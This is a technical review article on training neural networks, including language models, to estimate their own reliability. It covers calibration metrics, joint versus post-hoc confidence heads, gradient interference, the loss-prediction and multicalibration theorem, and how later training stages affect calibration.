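# Training a Predictor to Estimate Its Own Reliability, and What This Does to Its Predictions

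## Predictors, confidence heads and joint training

A neural network can estimate how likely each of its predictions is to be right. Researchers have added such estimates to image classifiers, programs that predict protein shapes, game-playing systems and language models. Often a single network learns to produce both the prediction and the estimate in the same training run. Training the estimate can then make the predictions better or worse.

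Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, built a simple system of this kind. Its predictor, the network that does the main task, is an image classifier. It takes a small colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000, and assigns a probability to each of ten labels, such as dog, cat or ship. Its answer is the most probable label. They attached a much smaller module, ConfidNet, which uses the numbers in a late layer of the classifier to compute one score between 0 and 1. A low score means the label is probably wrong.

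The most common reason for wanting such a score is abstention. The user sets a threshold, and the system withholds every label whose score falls below it. The picture can then go to a person or a backup system, or set off an alarm. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A car should rely on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnosis network with low confidence should pass the patient to a doctor. A score also helps people find errors afterwards, since someone with time to check a hundred labels can choose the hundred with the lowest scores.

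The classifier's top probability can serve as a confidence score, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats it as the standard baseline for catching misclassified images. A second estimate is worth adding only where it improves on that score.

### Loss, gradient and shared layers

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is organized in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixels and the last outputs label probabilities. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how bad the output is compared with the correct answer. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30.

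The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter slightly against its slope, and training repeats this many thousands of times. The software finds the slopes by working backwards from the loss through every layer that contributed to it, and a layer that the gradient never reaches does not change.

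Suppose the network has two small output modules, called heads, on top of a trunk of shared layers. The main head produces the label and the confidence head produces the score. Each head has its own loss, and the gradients of both losses update the trunk. These gradients can conflict, which is called gradient interference. For example, if the main loss has a slope of +0.3 with respect to one shared parameter and the confidence loss has a slope of −0.5, the sum is −0.2, so the training step raises the parameter. This improves the score but makes the label worse.

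A stop-gradient, also called detaching, is an instruction in the training code to treat a quantity as a constant when computing gradients. The value still passes forward, but no gradient passes back through it. With a stop-gradient between the shared layers and the confidence head, the head still learns from the shared layers' output, but its errors don't change those layers.

### Calibration and ranking

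A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of being right. Guo and colleagues put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, if $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

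$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Guo and colleagues group predictions into confidence bands of equal width. The University of Washington's *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* groups them by exact confidence value, which is easier for a few answers.

A calibrated score may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this separation is AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random ranking gives 0.5, and ties count as half. The table below shows the scores three imaginary estimators give to ten answers, six of which are right.

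| Answer | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
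| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Estimator A is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns 0.6 to every answer and 60% of the answers are right. It is useless for abstention, because any threshold keeps all ten answers or rejects all ten. Estimator B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its confidences are far too low to read as probabilities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes an extreme version of B, in which no confidence exceeds one in a thousand and AUROC is still perfect. Estimator C is calibrated and ranks moderately well. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it orders 12 correctly, ties on 10 and reverses 2, so its AUROC is 17/24, with each tie counted as half. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both calibration and ranking. It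 is 0.24 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.20 for C, and lower is better.

B's fault is easier to fix than A's. A simple rescaling would calibrate B's numbers, and *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that AUROC stays the same under any recalibration that preserves the ranking. Rescaling can't help A, because A gives every picture the same value. Better ranking requires information about the individual picture, which is the main reason for letting a confidence head read the predictor's internal layers.

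Estimating confidence is also different from raising it. Adding 0.2 to every number in column C leaves AUROC at 0.71 but raises ECE from 0 to 0.2. Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can lower its loss further by raising the probabilities it gives its chosen labels. In part of one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

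Some added losses are designed to push confidence in one direction. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained a confidence branch with the penalty $-\log c$, which shrinks as the confidence $c$ approaches 1, whether or not the answer is right. The main loss counteracts this push, but they found that $c$ still often drifted to 1 for every picture until they adjusted the penalty's weight during training. A true confidence objective rewards $c$ for matching the outcome. One example is $(c - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which lowers confidence on errors as readily as it raises it on successes.

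### The joint loss and the four routes

Joint training adds the two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{conf}}.$$

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, trained image networks on a loss of this form, with a head that predicted the size of the main loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the confidence objective counts. In the example of the two slopes, $\lambda = 1$ gave a sum of −0.2, so the confidence objective determined the sign. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the sum would be +0.25, and the main objective would determine it. The constant has no natural value, and Yoo and Kweon set it to 1 for classifying pictures and to 0.0001 for locating human joints, where the main loss was only about 0.001.

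To see how the predictor can change, write its parameters into the formula. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the shared layers and main head, and $\phi$ for those of the confidence head. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$,

$$\mathcal{L} = w \cdot L_{\text{main}}\bigl(f_\theta(x),\, y\bigr) + \lambda\, L_{\text{conf}}\bigl(u_\phi(e_\theta(x)),\; t(f_\theta(x), y)\bigr).$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the prediction, $e_\theta(x)$ the output of the shared layers, $u_\phi$ the estimate, and $t$ the target that the estimate should match. The weight $w$ on the example is 1 in ordinary training. The predictor's parameters appear in three places: the prediction scored by the main loss, the features fed to the confidence head, and the target, which measures how well the predictor did. If a designer makes $w$ depend on the estimate, the parameters also appear in $w$. These are the four routes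 by which a confidence objective can influence the predictions.

- Shared layers: the confidence loss reshapes the features from which the main head also works.
- Weighting of the main loss: if $w$ depends on the estimate, the predictor learns more from some examples than from others according to its confidence in them.
- The quantity being estimated: the gap between estimate and target also closes when the target moves, so training can alter the predictor's performance to fit the estimate.
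- The choice of answer: where a model picks one answer among many, as a language model does, a reward for accurate confidence favours answers whose correctness is easy to forecast.

A numerical example makes the third route clearer. Suppose the head predicts a loss of 0.9 for a picture on which the actual loss is 0.2. Training should lower the estimate towards 0.2, but a squared-error confidence loss falls just as much if the actual loss rises towards 0.9, which means a worse prediction. Detaching the target prevents this.

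The target $t$ can be the size of the main loss, or a 1 or 0 for right or wrong. Corbière and colleagues instead used the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label, which is available in training but not in use. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, a predictor trained on this target detected errors somewhat better than one trained on the 1 or 0 (49.9% against 48.0% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how cleanly low scores pick out the errors). They suspect that the finer target helps because a good classifier makes few errors to learn from. *ViLU* (2025), a failure predictor for models that match pictures with text, uses the right-or-wrong target rather than the loss. The best target probably depends on how many errors there are.

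### Four arrangements

How confidence training can affect predictions depends on which parameters the confidence loss updates, and when. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) divides existing methods into those that add modules to predict correctness and those that build failure detection into the main training. A finer division into four arrangements is more useful for tracing how the confidence loss affects predictions.

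In fully joint training, gradients from both losses update the shared layers throughout training. *SelectiveNet* (2019), for example, trains a shared body of layers together with a prediction head, a selection head that accepts or rejects each prediction, and an auxiliary head used only during training to improve the shared features. Joint training lets the shared layers develop features useful for judging reliability as well as for the task, but the two objectives can interfere with each other.

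Joint training with a stop-gradient keeps the single training run but blocks the gradient from the confidence head to the shared layers. A stop-gradient at the entrance to the head closes only the first route, and one on the target closes only the third. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) started with a detached target and found they still had to add a stop-gradient between the head and the shared layers. A stop-gradient also doesn't prevent confidence from weighting the main loss, because a detached confidence value can still multiply it. The stop-gradient can also be added partway through training. In image classification, Yoo and Kweon trained jointly for 120 passes through the data and cut the gradient for the remaining 80.

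A third option is to train a separate model on the same data, either alongside the predictor or after it, with no layers shared between them. In the second phase of their work, Corbière and colleagues trained the confidence model after the classifier, copying the classifier's lower layers and letting the confidence loss adjust the copy. Error detection on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 labels, rose from 71.3% to 73.6% on the same precision-recall measure. This approach left the classifier unchanged but roughly doubled the computation.

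Post-hoc training fits the confidence estimate after the predictor has been trained and frozen. ConfidNet's first phase does this, and *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026) does the same for music classification, with a head on the next-to-last layer of a frozen classifier. Because the predictor can't change, training the confidence estimate can't affect it through any of the four routes. Freezing the predictor also saves time. Kirchhof and colleagues stored the frozen layers' outputs once and trained the head on them, which cut one training run from 18 days to under two and a half hours.

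The weakness of post-hoc training is that there may be too few errors to train on. A predictor that has nearly memorised its training set makes few mistakes there, and it may make no more on new data. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on held-out pictures instead of the training pictures, error detection for a small network on handwritten digits dropped from 59.7% to 38.2%, because the held-out set was smaller and the network was over 97% accurate on it too. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 96% on the training pictures and 66% on the held-out ones, using held-out pictures improved error detection very slightly.

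A confidence estimator trained on a frozen predictor can also become less reliable if the predictor is later updated. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained confidence estimators on early saved versions of open language models and applied them to later versions. They focused on questions that one version answers correctly and another incorrectly, where a score based only on question difficulty cannot succeed. The estimators did worse on these questions than estimators trained on the later versions, even when the two were about equally good over the full set of questions. Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that a great many confidence functions fit any single version of a model, but only some of them depend on what the model knows. Updating the predictor is therefore a reason to retrain the estimator, or at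 least to test it again on the questions whose answers have changed.

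## What a second estimate adds to the predictor's own probabilities

A predictor that outputs probabilities already implies an estimate of its own loss. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.7 probability of recovering. Its squared loss will be $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$ if the patient recovers and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if not. If 0.7 is the true probability, the average loss over many such patients is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, which can be calculated from the model's probability without a confidence head. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, call this figure the self-entropy estimate and ask when a separately trained estimator can beat it. They prove that one can only where the model's probabilities are wrong for some group of inputs that the estimator can pick out, and that its estimates then also show how to correct those probabilities.

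### Premises of the result

The proof concerns a label $y$ that is either 0 or 1, and a predictor that gives a probability $p$ that $y$ is 1. The loss must be bounded. It must also be proper, which means that its expected value is lowest when $p$ equals the true probability. Squared loss meets both conditions, and so does logarithmic loss if $p$ stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1.

Write $H(p)$ for the expected loss when $p$ is the true probability. For squared loss this is $p(1-p)$, which gives the 0.21 above. If the true probability is instead $p^*$, the expected loss is

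$$L = H(p) + (p^* - p)\,H'(p),$$

where $H'(p)$ is the slope of $H$, equal to $1-2p$ for squared loss. The self-entropy estimate is therefore off by exactly $(p^*-p)H'(p)$. Where $p$ is correct, this error is zero, and a second estimate has nothing left to find.

A loss predictor is any function that estimates the loss on an input. Gollakota and colleagues define its advantage as the mean squared error of the self-entropy estimate minus the mean squared error of the loss predictor. Both errors are averages over the population of inputs, so memorising training examples does not by itself give a loss predictor an advantage.

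The other half of the theorem uses multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated overall and within subgroups, such as women over sixty or patients from one hospital. Formally, the average of $(y-p)\,c$ must be close to zero for every test function $c$ in a chosen class, where each $c$ takes values between −1 and 1. A test function can be 1 inside a subgroup and 0 outside it, or it can vary smoothly. The strictness of the requirement depends on the class, because a model fails only if this average is far from zero for some function in it.

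### A worked example

Suppose a model gives every patient a 0.7 probability of recovery, but 90% of the younger half recover and 50% of the older half do. The model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, because 70% of all patients recover, but it fails multicalibration with respect to age.

| | Younger half | Older half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True recovery rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
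| Model's probability | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Self-entropy estimate of the loss | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Actual mean loss | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Mean loss after correction | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The self-entropy estimate is right on average but wrong for each half of the patients. A loss predictor with access to the patient's age can learn the correct values for the two halves, 0.13 and 0.29. Its mean squared error is 0.0272, which is 0.0064 lower than the self-entropy estimate's 0.0336. Most of the error remains because no one can foresee which individual patients will recover.

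The first direction of the theorem is that a good loss predictor implies a fault in the model. If a loss predictor has an advantage, the difference $\delta$ between its estimate and the self-entropy estimate must be correlated with the errors of the self-entropy estimate, which equal $(y-p)H'(p)$. The average of $\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)$ is therefore at least half the advantage, so the model fails multicalibration with $\delta H'(p)$ as the test function. In the example, $\delta$ is −0.08 for younger patients and +0.08 for older ones, and $H'(0.7)$ is −0.4. The average is 0.0064, twice the guaranteed minimum.

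The formula for $L$ can also be used to correct the model's probabilities. Solving it for the true probability gives $p^* = p + (L - H(p))/H'(p)$. For younger patients this is $0.7 + (0.13-0.21)/(-0.4) = 0.9$, and for older patients it is $0.7 + (0.29-0.21)/(-0.4) = 0.5$. Once the model uses these probabilities, its mean loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The self-entropy estimate is then correct in both halves, so the loss predictor no longer has an advantage.

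The second direction starts from a known fault, such as an auditor's finding that the model's probabilities are 0.2 too low for the young and 0.2 too high for the old. Let $\delta$ be −1 for the young and +1 for the old. The average of $\delta\,H'(p)\,(y-p)$ is 0.08, and adding $0.08\,\delta$ to the self-entropy estimate gives the correct losses, 0.13 for the young and 0.29 for the old. The theorem guarantees an advantage of at least $0.08^2 = 0.0064$, which is exactly what this loss predictor has. Together, the two directions put the multicalibration error between half the best advantage and its square root, though the square-root bound uses a slightly larger class of loss predictors.

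### Where a second estimate can still help

A predictor can be unsound even when the second estimate has no advantage over the predictor's own. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a model which assigns 0.5 to everyone has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so its estimate of its own loss is perfect even if its probabilities are badly wrong. At 0.5 the slope $H'$ is zero and the repair formula does not work. Every strictly proper loss has one such point, but its location depends on the loss, so they suggest checking with several losses.

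The faults a loss predictor can find also depend on its inputs. If it receives only $p$, it can detect ordinary miscalibration, such as the general overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers. Adding the original inputs lets it detect miscalibration within subgroups too. Access to the predictor's internal layers helps a confidence head mainly when the head is too small to compute the same features from the input.

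A loss predictor may have information that the predictor never had. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network trained on X-rays from many hospitals. One hospital may also hold patient histories and doctors' notes. Even if the network has extracted all the relevant information from the X-ray, a loss predictor with the notes can beat the network's self-entropy estimate. The hospital could also use the notes to improve the diagnosis.

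The experiments tested the theory on two standard tabular datasets, one on credit default with 13 subgroups and one on bank marketing with 15, using six kinds of predictor and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the predictor was worse calibrated in its worst subgroup. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were well calibrated, and a neural loss predictor had almost no advantage over them in any subgroup. These results support the theorem, but they come from small models on tabular data, so they don't show how large the advantage is for a big image or language model.

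If a network has a main head and a loss-prediction head, like Yoo and Kweon's, the theorem implies that either the second head does little better than the self-entropy estimate at the end of training, or the main head still has a correctable fault. Gollakota and colleagues prefer the first outcome. They compare it to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. The detector is useful during training, but ideally it ends up unable to distinguish fake images from real ones. The second head could likewise expose faults during training that the main head then corrects. These alternatives apply only to predictors that output probabilities for their answers. A program that outlines objects in a picture may have no self-entropy estimate, in which case a second head adds new information.

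### Free text and its many wordings

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3, "The capital of France is Paris" 0.1, and sentences about Rome the remaining 0.2. The most probable wording has a probability of only 0.4, but the three answers that mean Paris add up to 0.8, and only that total is a sensible candidate for the model's confidence in its answer.

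Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define confidence over meanings. They sample many answers to a question and use another language model to reduce each one to a short canonical form. The share of the most common form is the model's semantic confidence. If $B(z)$ is the meaning of text $z$, the probability of meaning $k$ for question $x$ is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

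This turns the language model into a classifier with meanings as its labels, and one can then ask whether it is calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of when semantic confidence should be calibrated closely resembles the argument about loss prediction. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from every wording of its most likely answer to those questions. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and it should already have made such an easy improvement. But the model has to make the adjustment from the first token on, so it must be able to predict which meaning it will end up expressing. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains, but they support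 the other steps only with experiments and proofs of weaker claims.

Results from four datasets, using models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, matched this account. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first, since a model usually can't predict the result of a calculation before doing it. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

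The theory of loss prediction therefore applies only partly to free text. Calculating the model's own estimate requires many samples and a judgement about which texts mean the same thing. The correction is also less complete. The patient example had only two outcomes, so lowering one probability from 0.7 raised the other by the same amount. If "Paris" is probably wrong, its probability should fall, but we don't know which other city's should rise.

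Agreement among samples can also mislead when a question has many right answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured how varied a model's answers were, expecting variety to indicate ignorance. On programming problems, this signal became less useful as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) still bases a training reward on agreement in meaning.

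### P(True) and P(IK)

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried two other ways around the problem of wording. They worked mainly with pretrained models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Both methods turn the estimate into a yes-or-no question, so the model's probabilities are easy to read.

P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its own answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability it assigns to (A) is P(True). Kadavath and colleagues did not train any weights for this. Calibration was poor without worked examples in the prompt and reasonably good with 20. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them improved the estimate on short-answer tasks and helped less on long solutions.

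P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has written anything. Estimating it did require training. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output head, read at the last token of the question, and trained it together with all the language model's weights. The labels described the original model, but training changed every layer, so strictly speaking the finished estimator predicts the original model's success.

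On the trivia questions it was trained for, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The same estimator reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on predicting the missing last word of a passage, and its calibration on new tasks was often bad. Training on the word-prediction task as well raised the AUROC on that task to 0.853. P(IK) also depended on more than the topic of the question. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopaedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had included no such articles.

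An accurate P(IK) could still reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained estimators for two 12-billion-parameter models that had learned from different text, and compared the estimators on questions that only one model answered correctly.

| Questions answered correctly by | Mean estimate from model A | Mean estimate from model B |
|---|---|---|
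| Model A only | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Model B only | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave estimates that were only about six percentage points higher on the questions it could answer itself. Most of the signal probably came from the general difficulty of the questions.

### What later training does to confidence

Most language models go through further training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce example answers, using the same loss as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Preference training widens the gap in probability between the better and worse answers in each pair.

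Rewarding a model for correct verdicts can make its confidence inaccurate. Suppose a model must judge an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, and let $q$ be the probability it gives to "Yes". With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest when the model is completely certain, at $q = 1$. The loss used in supervised fine-tuning has the expected value $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, the answer's actual chance of being right.

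In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make a broader form of this argument and test it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters. They trained it separately with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO (a common reinforcement learning method) and DPO (a common preference training method). Each run lasted 1,600 steps and used the same 35,000 examples from the training sets of their benchmarks, which cover reading, common sense, news topics, school mathematics and trivia. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as in P(True). The averages over seven tests were as follows.

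| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After preference training | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes confidence reliable, while reinforcement learning and preference training degrade it. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Compared with the starting model, reinforcement learning left AUROC almost unchanged and slightly improved calibration, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the trained model's higher accuracy. Only preference training lowered AUROC. Both methods look poor mainly in comparison with supervised fine-tuning. The starting model's own training had ended with reinforcement learning, and the experiment includes no version from before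 that stage. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that supervised fine-tuning makes confidence more reliable than that the earlier reinforcement learning had made it less reliable.

The sharpening is still visible in individual groups of answers. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to a set of yes-or-no reading questions into tenths by confidence. In the second-lowest tenth, the model trained by reinforcement learning had an average confidence of 1.000 and was right 72% of the time. The fine-tuned model averaged 0.755 and was right 75% of the time.

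This mattered in practice when documents were searched only for trivia questions where the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions searched only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those values. With the fine-tuned model, the share rose from under 2% to over 83%. At one setting, searching for 58% of the questions gave 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for all of them.

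Xie and colleagues trained only one small model and tested it on the same benchmarks that supplied the training examples, which limits how far the result generalizes. Those examples included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the fine-tuned model was trained directly on self-evaluation. The other two runs also trained on these questions but gained less from them, which suggests that the objective matters and not just the data. The preference run was a weak test for mathematics and trivia because the rejected answer in every pair was an empty string. Fine-tuning also slightly reduced accuracy on trivia without documents, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

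Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models are calibrated and instruction-trained ones are not. This is broader evidence that instruction training damages calibration, but they compared finished models, which differ in more than one stage of training.

A simple adjustment may correct some of the damage. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences was very poorly calibrated. They then divided the scores behind its probabilities by 2.5, which makes all the probabilities less extreme, and this largely fixed calibration on three different tests. Such rescaling works when training has exaggerated the probabilities but kept their order, and the nearly constant AUROC in Xie and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run is consistent with this. However, rescaling can't change AUROC for a yes-or-no judgement. Confidence on the school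 mathematics problems was a judgement of this kind, and supervised fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.773 to 0.897, so it must have changed which answers received higher confidence.

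## Confidence gradients in shared layers

A confidence head can help or harm the predictions through the shared layers, depending on how far the gradients of the two losses agree. Researchers have measured harm most clearly in image-processing networks, and they usually remedy it with a stop-gradient.

### Two losses that share a parameter

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates gradient interference with a one-parameter model. The main loss is $(\theta-10)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=10$, and the added loss is $\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$. At $\theta=-20$, their slopes are −60 and −40. Both losses fall as $\theta$ rises, so the added loss speeds up progress on the main task. At $\theta=5$, the slopes are −10 and +10, and any step that improves one loss worsens the other.

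If the two losses have equal weight, the slopes cancel at $\theta=5$ and training stops there, with a main loss of 25 instead of 0. If the added loss has weight $w$, the total is lowest where $2(\theta-10)+2w\theta=0$, which gives

$$\theta = \frac{10}{1+w}.$$

A weight of 0.1 gives $\theta=9.09$ and a main loss of 0.83. A smaller weight reduces the damage further but never removes it.

A network with millions of parameters may avoid this trade-off. Suppose the main loss were $(\theta_1-10)^2$ and the added loss $\theta_2^2$. Both would reach zero at $\theta_1=10$ and $\theta_2=0$, because neither depends on the other's parameter. Similarly, a large image network usually has many parameter settings that label the training pictures equally well, and some of them may also provide good features for judging confidence. Joint training could then find one of those settings without making the labels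 less accurate.

But training starts from one setting and follows the slopes for a limited number of steps, so it can end up somewhere worse for the main task even if some setting suits both losses. Starting from a well-trained network doesn't prevent this. At $\theta=10$, the main slope is zero and the added slope is 20, so the first step moves $\theta$ away from the main optimum. Similarly, when someone attaches a new confidence head to a pretrained network, the main gradient is small, but the head starts with random parameters and can send back a large gradient that has little to do with the task. The main loss on the training pictures may not reveal the damage, because settings that label those pictures equally well can differ on new ones.

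### Using the added gradient only when it agrees

Du and colleagues propose a rule for deciding, at each training step, whether to use the added gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the main loss with respect to the shared parameters and $h$ the gradient of the added loss. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(g,h) = \frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|\,\|h\|},$$

where $g\cdot h$ multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the products, and $\|g\|$ is the length of $g$. The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The shared layers receive $g+h$ when the cosine is zero or more, and $g$ alone when it is negative. The added head's own parameters always receive their gradient, so the head keeps learning.

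A small step of size $\alpha$ along $-(g+h)$ changes the main loss by about $-\alpha(\|g\|^2 + g\cdot h)$. If $g\cdot h$ is not negative, that step lowers the main loss at least as much as a step without the added gradient would. In the one-parameter example, a run that starts at $\theta = -20$ uses both gradients until $\theta$ passes 0, then uses only the main loss's gradient, and ends at 10 instead of 5.

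Du and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough. They don't guarantee that it converges faster than training on the main loss alone, and they construct cases in which their rule is slower. A step that reduces the loss more can still lead to a longer path to the minimum.

In one of their tests, the main task was to recognise upright handwritten digits, and the added task was to recognise the same digits rotated by a fixed angle. The table gives the error on the main task, averaged over ten runs.

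| Rotation in the added task | Main task alone | Both losses added | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.14% | 2.19% | 2.11% |
| 45° | 2.15% | 2.36% | 2.10% |
| 90° | 2.17% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| 135° | 2.11% | 2.50% | 2.37% |
| 180° | 2.20% | 2.23% | 2.21% |

The rule removed all the harm at 45° but only a third of it at 135°. The standard deviations are between 0.08 and 0.22 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. In another test, on pairs of unrelated image classes such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the rule began to block the harmful gradient only after about 15,000 steps.

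The trouble comes partly from noise. Each training step estimates the gradients from a small batch of examples, so the cosine can have the wrong sign, which can make the rule discard useful gradients. When Du and colleagues trained a simulated agent to imitate a perfect teacher, adding the two losses worked better than their rule.

They also point out that a cosine of 1 is not especially useful, because adding an identical gradient only makes the step longer. An added loss helps mostly when its gradient partly agrees with the main one, because it can then build features that help reduce the main loss later. In principle, a step that raises the main loss now could do this too, and the rule would reject it, though they did not see this happen in practice. They tested the rule on image classes, rotated digits and game play, so it is still unclear how well it works with a confidence loss.

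### Loss prediction from 2019 to 2024

The best-studied confidence head of this kind predicts the size of the main loss. Yoo and Kweon designed it for active learning, in which a model helps choose the data that people label next. They trained the network and the head together on 1,000 labelled pictures, had people label the 1,000 candidates with the highest predicted losses, and then repeated the cycle. The head takes the outputs of several of the network's middle layers, averages each one over the picture, and combines the results into a single number.

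They first trained the head on the squared difference between the predicted and actual loss. This failed, because the actual losses shrink as the network learns, and the head mostly followed their general level instead of learning which pictures were harder. They replaced it with a loss that compares two pictures at a time. If $l_i$ and $l_j$ are the actual losses and $\hat l_i$ and $\hat l_j$ the predicted ones, the loss for the pair is

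$$\max\bigl(0,\; -s\,(\hat l_i - \hat l_j) + \xi\bigr),$$

where $s$ is 1 if $l_i > l_j$ and −1 otherwise, and $\xi$ is a margin, which they set to 1. Suppose the actual losses are 0.9 and 0.2 and the predictions are 0.5 and 0.4. The order is right but the gap is only 0.1, so the loss is 0.9. It reaches zero once the first prediction exceeds the second by 1. The actual losses matter only through their order, so the head can ignore their overall level.

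The size of the main loss caused a different problem in speech recognition. *Loss Prediction* (2021) describes a joint model in which the gradients easily grew out of control and the head failed to learn, because the two losses had very different scales. The remedy was an error measure that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The linear part keeps the slope constant, whereas a squared error has a slope of 200 when a prediction is off by 100.

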